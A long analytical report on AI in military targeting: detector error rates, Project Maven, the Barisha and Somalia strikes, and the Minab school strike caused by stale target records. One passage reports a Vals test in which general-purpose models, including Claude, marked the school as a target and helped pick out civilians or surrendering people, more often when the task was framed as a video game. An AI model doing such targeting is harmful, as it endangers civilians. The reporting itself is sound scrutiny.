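| 100 | 99,900 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

Multiplying odds gives the same results. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a military object as a civilian one (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so an alert multiplies the odds that an object is military by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 per cent. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent.

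A detector that works well at an evacuated front line can therefore be nearly useless in a town. In the area with 9,900 civilian objects, a threshold of 0.8 would help, but the program would still report 99 civilian objects along with 70 military ones, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong. The force would also miss 30 targets instead of 10. To make nine out of ten alerts right while still finding 90 targets, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

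A high accuracy figure can hide these errors. At the threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95 per cent. A program that never reported anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

Analysts can reject false alerts before they lead to strikes. If analysts recognised 95 per cent of the 495 false alerts and kept all the correct ones, about 25 of the 115 approved targets, or roughly one in five, would still be civilian objects. Analysts may do worse than this, because an image that misleads the detector can mislead them too.

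Repeated surveillance adds chances for error. If each day's result were independent, a civilian lorry with a 5 per cent risk of a false alert each day would have a 40 per cent risk of at least one in ten days. In practice, a detector tends to give the same result for the same lorry carrying the same load, so most lorries face a lower risk and a few face a much higher one.

### Why detectors do worse in the field

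Engineers measure error rates on test images, usually from the same collection as the training images. Those rates hold in the field only if the images captured there resemble the test images.

A network trained on film of dry scrubland may have learnt to pick out vehicles against pale ground and may fail on dark soil or among trees. Snow covers outlines, dust blurs them, and a low sun throws shadows that look like part of the vehicle. Soldiers hide launchers under nets and branches. An enemy can also use decoys or patterns designed to confuse the detector.

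Such changes can affect both error rates at once. Suppose that in new terrain the detector finds 60 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the civilian ones. In the area with 9,900 civilian objects, it would flag 60 military objects and 990 civilian ones, so only about 6 per cent of its alerts would be right. The scores on the screen might look as high as before, so the analysts would have no warning.

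In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, the lawyer Viveros Álvarez (2024) describes brittleness as a system's inability to perform correctly on data unlike anything seen in training. In her example, enemy fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, and the system then treats all school buses and ambulances as legitimate targets. A detector would not normally draw that conclusion by itself during a mission. The error could occur if engineers added footage of the misused ambulance to the training data under the label "hostile vehicle", with too few ordinary ambulances to balance it.

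Training data can cause other errors. Viveros Álvarez warns that a system might treat every civilian man as a combatant because the people who built the data set made that assumption. She also doubts the value of synthetic (computer-generated) training images, which are often inaccurate. Synthetic images can fill gaps, for instance where nobody has film of a rare launcher in snow, but testers still need real film to check whether the training worked.

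### When recognising the object is not enough

Suppose a detector recognises white pickup trucks perfectly. A district has 1,000 of them, and fighters drive 20. A force that treated every white pickup as hostile would still be wrong about 98 per cent of them. The detector identifies the type of vehicle, but whether a vehicle is a military objective also depends on how people are using it.

How well image recognition can separate lawful targets from unlawful ones depends on the kind of war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defends autonomous weapons against the claim that they cannot tell the two apart. It argues that much of the fighting between regular armies is aimed at equipment, so distinction mostly means recognising tanks, jet fighters or ammunition depots. Soldiers in such wars also usually wear uniforms, which software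 can compare with known patterns. The attacker still has to limit the risk to civilians nearby.

In many wars, fighters may wear civilian clothes, and civilians may take up arms for a day and return to their farms. A detector that outputs "man with rifle" cannot distinguish a fighter from a herder guarding his animals. Recognizing a uniform is not always enough to identify a lawful target either, because the law protects military medics and chaplains, soldiers who surrender, and soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves.

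The article argues that the law requires only a clear sign of surrender, such as raised hands after laying down arms, and that machines can recognise such signs without having to infer the enemy's intentions. For the wounded, it relies on the standard of reasonably available information. An infantryman in a trench can hear a man scream and see that he has no weapon, but a pilot often cannot, so the law does not expect the pilot to recognise every wounded soldier.

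This reading of the rule is sound, but the duty to make every feasible check still applies. If a commander could send a drone closer but relies on a distant camera only to save time, the force is partly responsible for the poor image.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concedes that an autonomous anti-tank weapon may attack heavy construction vehicles that match its target profile. It argues that this makes particular uses of the weapon unlawful, rather than the weapon itself, and that a reliable system's errors are fairly predictable. Viveros Álvarez disputes that the errors are predictable, because no laboratory can reproduce every situation in war. Predictability probably depends on the sensor. A missile that homes in on one radar frequency has a simple target profile, so a planner can check which other transmitters in the area use that frequency. An image detector has no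 profile that a planner can check this way, so the planner can predict its errors only after testing it in similar terrain and counting the civilian vehicles that resemble the target.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The best-known military programme to use such detectors is Project Maven. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics, according to *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson about her book on the programme. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the programme day to day.

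Cukor had served in Afghanistan in the 2000s, where poor intelligence led to wrongly identified targets and needless deaths among civilians and American personnel. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story says that Cukor's team mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers and does not seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties. A team most worried about missing an enemy has reason to set the threshold low.

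Google was an early partner. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, the company withdrew in 2018, and Palantir took over.

The name Maven now covers both detectors trained on images and video from drones, satellites and other sensors, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for viewing many sources of information on one screen. Manson described the platform to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that give details such as coordinates, what is at the spot and whether it is friendly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, later adopted Project Maven. According to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an article from The Independent reposted by Newswav, the software also uses radar to detect movement and track targets.

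When a strike goes wrong, a report that the force "used Maven" may mean that a detector found the target, or only that staff planned the strike on a platform that displayed a target from another source. In the second case, a better detector might not have changed the outcome.

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in May 2024 extended the platform to thousands of users at five US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field. Manson told Hendrix that every combatant command was using it by April 2026. NATO also uses it. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. This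 figure does not show how many of the targets a detector found.

The US military rarely says whether it used the software in a particular strike. But in February 2024, after US air strikes in Iraq, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. According to Newswav, the Pentagon first found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. In a later review, it acknowledged one civilian casualty. That admission does not establish whether the algorithms mistook something for a target or al-Rawi died near a real one.

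### Published accuracy figures

The oldest figures come from Manson's book. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept, reports that the first generation of Maven models, from the programme's first years, had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent.

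Manson reported in Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

Both sets of figures are now out of date and hard to interpret. "Accuracy below 30 per cent" could mean that the detector found fewer than 30 of every 100 vehicles, so the main result was missed targets, or that fewer than 30 of every 100 alerts were right, so the main result was false alerts, which endanger civilians. Useful figures would include both rates, along with the terrain, weather and detection threshold. Outsiders seldom get such details because armed forces often keep their systems and training data secret, as Viveros Álvarez notes.

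More recently, Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, tested whether leading general-purpose AI models would pick out targets in drone and satellite images, a task they were not built for. One test used satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 of the primary school in Minab, Iran, that a US strike hit in February 2026. The images showed a wall between the school and the military compound next to it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5, made by the US company Anthropic, marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model. When the researchers presented the images as scenes from a video game, the figure was 72 per cent.

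*Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* ("Civilians, ambulances and schools are military targets"), a Bulgarian account based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Vals tested models from eight companies. In a simulation with synthetic drone images, Claude Opus 5.5 helped pick out two small children and four adults who were civilians or had surrendered. OpenAI's models were among the best but also made mistakes.

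The school test is hard to translate into an error rate. The researchers asked the models for military targets, sometimes for no more than three, and counted the school as targeted whenever a box covered it or a marked point fell inside its outline. A loosely drawn box around the neighbouring compound could therefore count. The published accounts do not compare the models with human analysts who saw the same photographs. The test also did not establish that the US military used any of these models in the strike. It showed that a model can recognise buildings and still fail to distinguish a school from the base beside it.

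Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said current frontier AI systems "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Its spokesman said the uses in the report broke the company's rules.

### The vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria in October 2019 is one of the few known cases in which a Maven detector led to an attack on people who said they were civilians. At the time, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, combines Manson's account with a survivor's testimony.

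The survivor, 35-year-old Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. They passed about 300 metres from the raid. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound, and the people watching had missed the vehicle, but Maven's software detected it. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. His friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died.

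The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so Barakat's account of who was in the vehicle remains in dispute. The evidence for Maven's role is Manson's reporting.

If both accounts are right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, and people made the mistake afterwards, when they had to decide who was inside and whether the occupants posed a threat to the soldiers. A higher detection threshold would not necessarily have prevented this mistake, and a more accurate detector might have found the vehicle sooner.

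The software still affected the outcome, because without it nobody would have noticed the vehicle and fired on it. The same detection could have saved the raiding party if the vehicle had carried armed men. A detector can increase the number of hurried decisions soldiers have to make without giving them the information they need to decide well. Existing accounts do not include the label or score the screen displayed, or how long the commander took to decide.

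### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi used Somalia to examine whether detectors lead to more civilian deaths in general, which a single strike cannot show. The United States had fought al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, there for over a decade. According to Manson's reporting, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone film from Somalia, so their training data covered at least some of the terrain. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

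The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny relays the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
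| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the increase in strikes and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

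The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a difference of at least this size more than a quarter of the time. A few strikes with many victims can also greatly change the number of deaths per strike.

The larger number of strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up attacks, but other things changed too. In early 2017, President Trump made parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", according to The Nation. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. The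 Intercept names all these factors.

The rules had already begun to change in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops fighting al-Shabaab, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. The military no longer had to show that a target posed an immediate threat to an American. The two years "before Maven" are not a stable baseline because they include the old rules, these wider rules and several months of Trump's new ones.

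Another study of Airwars data, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, emphasises rules rather than software. It reviewed 884 US and US-led air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia between 2007 and May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the study linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to the harm that commanders may accept. Night attacks caused the largest share of casualties. This study is also a comparison of past events rather than an experiment, but its explanation would apply in Somalia even without Maven.

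The counts are uncertain. Airwars uses news reports, military statements, research by other organisations and social media posts. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) draws 329 likely US air strikes in Somalia from Airwars' records, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. The remaining 84 might include strikes by other forces. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Somali officials' references to "international partners" are poor evidence of American involvement, although covert American strikes have also passed as strikes by other forces.

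In October 2018, local media reported that a US drone strike near El Adde had wounded a woman and several children and killed up to ten al-Shabaab members. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2018) lists three to five injured civilians, classifies the strike as a single-source claim and grades the civilian harm as "contested".

Official figures are far lower. In early 2020 Africa Command maintained that its strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports, from the first half of 2019 alone, of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. This gap makes the official count a poor substitute for Airwars' records, even though some of the allegations may be wrong.

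Because of these problems, the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of a larger campaign and looser rules. The Intercept acknowledges this and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Its more cautious claim, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, fairly describes the Somali data but does not establish that Maven had no benefit. Looser rules could have raised the number of deaths per strike, and better detection could have offset part of that rise without the offset being visible in the totals.

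Supporters of the technology expect it to help protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* argues that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate, giving commanders more assurance that they can limit collateral damage. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Neither statement includes figures from Somalia that could test it.

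A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months, in similar places and under the same rules. Researchers would also need to know what the detector reported in each case and how the analysts interpreted it. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, another repost from The Independent, raises the possibility that the US military does not record its use of AI in individual air strikes. If so, even investigators with full access to the Pentagon's files could not make that comparison.

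## Outdated target records and the school strike in Minab

Armed forces choose many fixed targets, such as barracks and depots, from lists that intelligence staff build up over years. If a record is out of date, a force can strike the wrong place even when its cameras, software and missiles all work. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A US target record still described the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces.

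The US government has not published a report on the strike. Most of the known facts come from satellite images, witnesses, and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The strike and the death toll

The strike hit the school on a Saturday morning, during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) includes an interview with Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers. A preschool teacher told them that the first explosion shattered her classroom windows. She said that after the second, she led her five- and six-year-olds outside, saw the school in flames and told the children not to look back.

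Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Just Security counts three across the whole compound.

The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on protecting civilians, told The Intercept (2026) that the attackers had deliberately and precisely targeted the entire compound, including the school. NPR (2026) also reported that the school was hit in a precision strike on a group of buildings. Officers meant to hit the building, which they took for a military one, but not the pupils, so the strike was an unintended engagement caused by wrong data.

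Counts of the dead differ:

- **More than 150, including at least 123 children**, in Bloomberg's account of September 2026.
- **At least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers**, by Drop Site's count. Amnesty International also gives 156 dead and 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.
- **At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12**, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.
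- **At least 175**, the figure that Iranian authorities gave The New York Times, as Human Rights Watch (2026) reports.
- **At least 168 children and 14 teachers**, or 182 people, according to Iranian state media.
- **Nearly 200, including about 120 children**, in an earlier Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) carries.

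The figure of 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so someone may have confused the two. In March, an Iranian-American journalist said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any figures. That is no longer a good reason to doubt that very many children died, because Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, and Drop Site did its own interviews. The lower counts are probably more reliable than those of Iranian state media.

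### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show it in the same compound as the military base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, dozens of people seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of a CNN investigation.

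At least one American noticed the change. In 2019, an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran wrote a remark about the site in a digital tool. According to the June report in the Los Angeles Times, this tool was not linked to the official database from which the US military develops targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person.

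Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Kaine (2026) also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and how those concerns are reviewed. Without such procedures, a target can remain officially misclassified even after an analyst has noted the error.

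Old photographs do not fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used images that had not been updated in seven years, but images from about 2019 would already have shown the wall and the separate entrance, and probably the play markings. CNN's sources said the intelligence on the site was more than ten years old. Both accounts could be right if the written classification was older than the photographs. Reviewers would then have had photographs of a school and a text describing a naval facility, and may have relied on the text.

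### The old database and its replacement

CNN traced the outdated intelligence to two systems run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main producer of intelligence on foreign armed forces. The older one, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. It holds basic intelligence on foreign installations, forces and population centres, and is the national database for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. If a record isn't corrected, a school can therefore remain on a target list and be missing from the no-strike list.

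The database's weaknesses were well known. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the database did not meet current needs. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to replace it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. The auditors warned that the agency had not planned well enough how to consult the people who supply and use the intelligence.

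In October 2024, officials expected MARS to become fully operational about a year late, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). By June 2026, the full switch from MIDB was years behind schedule, both systems were in use, and official targeting data still relied on MIDB. Part of the reason is technical. C4ISRNET (2019) reported that some older military systems would be unable to use MARS and would still depend on MIDB, so the agency could not switch MIDB off.

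Finishing MARS on time might not have saved the school. The new system carries over all the data from the old one, including any wrong entries. It could have helped if it had linked the analyst's remark to the target record, since at least two tools that analysts use to comment on images have not been connected to the official database. But someone would still have had to read the remark and change the classification.

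Keeping such records current takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, the agencies used new satellite images and other intelligence to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. Updating the critical ones alone took more than a year.

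A small yearly rate of change adds up over such periods. Suppose that a hypothetical 1 per cent of a country's military sites change to another use each year. After ten years, about 9.6 per cent will have changed (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 10), so a list of 1,000 fixed sites that nobody has checked in that time would contain about 96 wrong entries. If staff had checked every site within the past year, it would contain about 10. The true rate in Iran is unknown, but the calculation shows why the age of a record matters even if it was correct when written.

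### Warnings and optional vetting

Before the war, officers and analysts hurried to update the records of thousands of Iranian targets but did not finish. They began with mobile targets and those they considered most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that fixed sites like the one in Minab were a lower priority and went largely unverified.

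This order made some sense, because a missile launcher can move within an hour and a building can't. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, as happened in Minab.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets marked old records. According to Antena 3, a senior officer had to approve a marked record before the site could go on the target list. Three people told CNN that senior commanders disregarded these warnings and approved the targets, and two of the three sources gave speed as the reason. The sources also said that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, officers could approve a marked record without anyone checking the site again.

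Target vetting, in which officials examine new images and settle disagreements about what a site is, could have provided that look. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised two months after the strike, describes vetting as an "optional process" that a commander may start once the command has a target list.

One likely reason for leaving the choice to commanders is that some targets are urgent. If full vetting were always required, a launcher could fire while analysts were still comparing old and new images. That reason does not apply to a fixed building on a list prepared years in advance. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. US Central Command (Centcom) vetted targets before the attack on Iran, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it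 remains unclear whether Centcom started the optional process. No member of its civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, reviewed the site.

### What Maven and its language model did

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported more than 3,000 in the first days. The Pentagon counted 13,000 in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying a report in The Atlantic.

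Planners in this campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, to prepare and rank target lists. Officials told Bloomberg that work staff had needed hours for in earlier conflicts took several minutes. They also said that the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was recommended as a target for the first day. This is the most direct evidence that the software processed the wrong record.

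Maven also contained Anthropic's language model Claude, but accounts of what Claude did differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes a narrower task in which Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents. Both accounts could be true, because a summary of intelligence reports may lead planners to a target. "Suggested" could mean that Claude found sites by itself or that it sorted sites already on a list.

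No published account establishes whether Claude processed the Minab record, which part of Maven recommended the site, or whether the officers' screens showed the age of the intelligence. The New Indian Express stresses that nothing shows an AI system decided to attack the school. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans always make the final decision on what to strike.

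### The dispute over the cause

Former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that those who collect intelligence and analyse satellite photographs were to blame. The site was a "deliberate target", one chosen in advance, and probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. AI at the time mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti concludes that the analysts missed public information about the school and changes in the images, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

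Other reports from that month also point to old data. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cited sources for this, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that an intelligence error probably caused the strike.

Six months later, Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's investigation gave a longer list: outdated intelligence, a compressed timetable, the missing civilian-harm review and too much reliance on Maven. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software.

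Most of these claims are compatible. The wrong classification was older than Maven, so Albergotti is right about where the error began. But his account does not settle why so many later checks failed. A program can work as its contract requires and still contribute to a mistake if its users think it checks something it does not. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not uncommon.

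CNN's sources said that software marked old records and commanders ignored the marks, while Bloomberg's said that staff relied on software to find old records and received no warning. These accounts could both be true if the marks appeared in a different program from Maven, so the planners who used Maven never saw them, or if senior commanders saw the warnings and their staff did not. Officials may also be shifting blame, since a failure by the software is a better excuse than ignoring a warning.

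What the commander knew about the record also matters legally. A commander who had no reason to doubt it made an honest, though perhaps careless, mistake, while one who knew it was years old and approved the strike without a check may have acted recklessly. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. It held that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the crime was launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding, and no court has tested the evidence.

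### The official position

President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school. By 11 March, a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Two days later, Hegseth announced a full investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. The investigators submitted their findings in April, but Centcom kept them under review.

Cooper told a House committee in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). An active base would not make the school a lawful target, because the school stood behind its own wall and pupils used it for lessons. It could justify a strike on the base itself, but planners who knew about the school would then have had to estimate the risk to the children.

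CNN reported in July that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month Trump told Fox News he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* also describes a provision in a House bill that would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline as long as it called the investigation ongoing, as it still did that month. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru reported that the Pentagon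 had still not named the causes of the strike.

Without the report, the account of overreliance on AI depends on anonymous officials who had direct knowledge of the inquiry but worked for the institution under investigation. The evidence that the target record was outdated is stronger, because several news organisations reported it separately and anyone can compare the satellite images.

### How new software can make an old record look current

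In a fictional example, an analyst classifies a building as an army barracks from an image taken in 2014. The army leaves in 2017, and a clinic moves in. Reviewers open the record in 2019, 2022 and 2025, find nothing in the file that contradicts the classification, and mark it as reviewed. In 2026, planning software imports the record onto a map that also shows the current positions of friendly aircraft. An officer looks at the map a minute after it was updated and sees the clinic labelled "barracks, reviewed 2025".

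Only the 2014 image is evidence of what the building was used for. The later dates show when somebody opened the file and when the program refreshed the display. An officer who does not know this may think someone confirmed last year that the building was a barracks. A good display would show the date of the last observation next to the classification, but planners with 1,000 targets to approve may still not read it.

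Software that combines documents without tracing where each claim came from can make a single record look like several sources that agree. If three intelligence reports take the building's classification from the same record, a language model that summarises them could write that "multiple reports" identify the building as a barracks. Nothing published shows that this happened in Minab.

Several human reviews may not catch an outdated classification if they all start from the same record. If four reviewers each looked at fresh, separate evidence and each noticed 80 per cent of wrong classifications, an error would get past all four in 0.16 per cent of cases (0.2⁴). If all four read only the old record, and it contains no sign of the change, none of them can notice the error. The Minab site passed through several stages, and The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that confidence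 in the wrong classification stayed high throughout.

A slower targeting process leaves more time for errors to be caught by chance. For example, a new image may arrive, or a colleague who knows the town may see the target list. Software that cuts hours of work to minutes also cuts this time, unless the force uses the saved time for checking. In February 2026, the United States used the saved time to strike more targets.

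Attacking more targets can also mean relying on less reliable records. Suppose that staff have refreshed the 300 most urgent of 2,000 records. A force that attacks 200 targets on the first day can choose them all from the refreshed group, but one that attacks 1,000 must take at least 700 from the rest. Targets further down the list tend to have had less attention, so five times as many strikes can lead to far more than five times as many errors. The real numbers are not public, but this pattern fits CNN's account of the order in which staff updated the records.

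The scale of the attack was a human decision. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and commanders could have ordered fewer strikes or postponed those based on old intelligence. But without software like Maven to prepare so many targets in time, they would have had to choose among them. Slower planning might have kept the school off the first day's list, though that might only have delayed the attack on it.

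### Would an automated cross-check have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have prevented the strike. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

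For this school, the claim is probably right about detection. The wall, the second entrance and the play markings had been visible for years, so a program comparing images from 2013 and 2025 would have had clear changes to detect. A search of listings near the coordinates could also have returned the word "school".

It is less certain that software would have interpreted the changes correctly. A new wall inside a base may separate a school from it or protect an ammunition store, and a program that detects the wall may not be able to determine which. Albergotti cites no test to support his view that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

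The program can also raise false alarms, because most military sites gain a building or a fence over ten years, and many bases have a clinic, a mosque or housing nearby. Suppose a force checks the records of 1,000 fixed targets, and 10 of the records are wrong. The program flags 9 of those, along with 20 per cent of the 990 correct ones (198). Analysts then have 207 alerts to examine, of which about 4 per cent point to a real error.

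At half an hour per alert, 207 alerts would take about 104 hours to check, or a little over ten hours each for ten analysts. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that a force planning a first strike days in advance would have time to check every alert, even if most were false. Keeping up with thousands of new targets over the following weeks would be harder.

Public maps may themselves omit a village school or still show one that has closed, and an enemy who knew of the check could register a missile depot as a kindergarten. A civilian listing should therefore lead a person to recheck the target, but should not remove it automatically. A missing listing is weak evidence that a building is military, because many civilian buildings appear on no public map.

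Albergotti describes a common practice in which human reviewers look at targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software that compares images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who has only the old information has little reason to suspect one, so the software that is best at finding changes may never run. To avoid this, it would have to run on every fixed target, even when no one was suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for the Minab site.

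After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but outsiders cannot judge how well they work without a count of errors found, errors missed and false alarms.

Even a perfect check would only have produced another warning. An analyst had already noticed the change in 2019, and CNN's sources say commanders approved records marked as out of date. Commanders might have taken an alert about the school more seriously than those marks, because it would have given them a specific reason to stop, while many targets on the list had last been verified ten years earlier.

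## Software that nominates people and buildings as targets

The Minab strike relied on an old classification of a single building. Other software nominates new targets in bulk by comparing people or buildings with known targets. The best-documented case is Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, in which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such software. Fortune (2024) noted that their accounts remained unverified, and the Israeli military denies much of what they said.

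### How a program scores people

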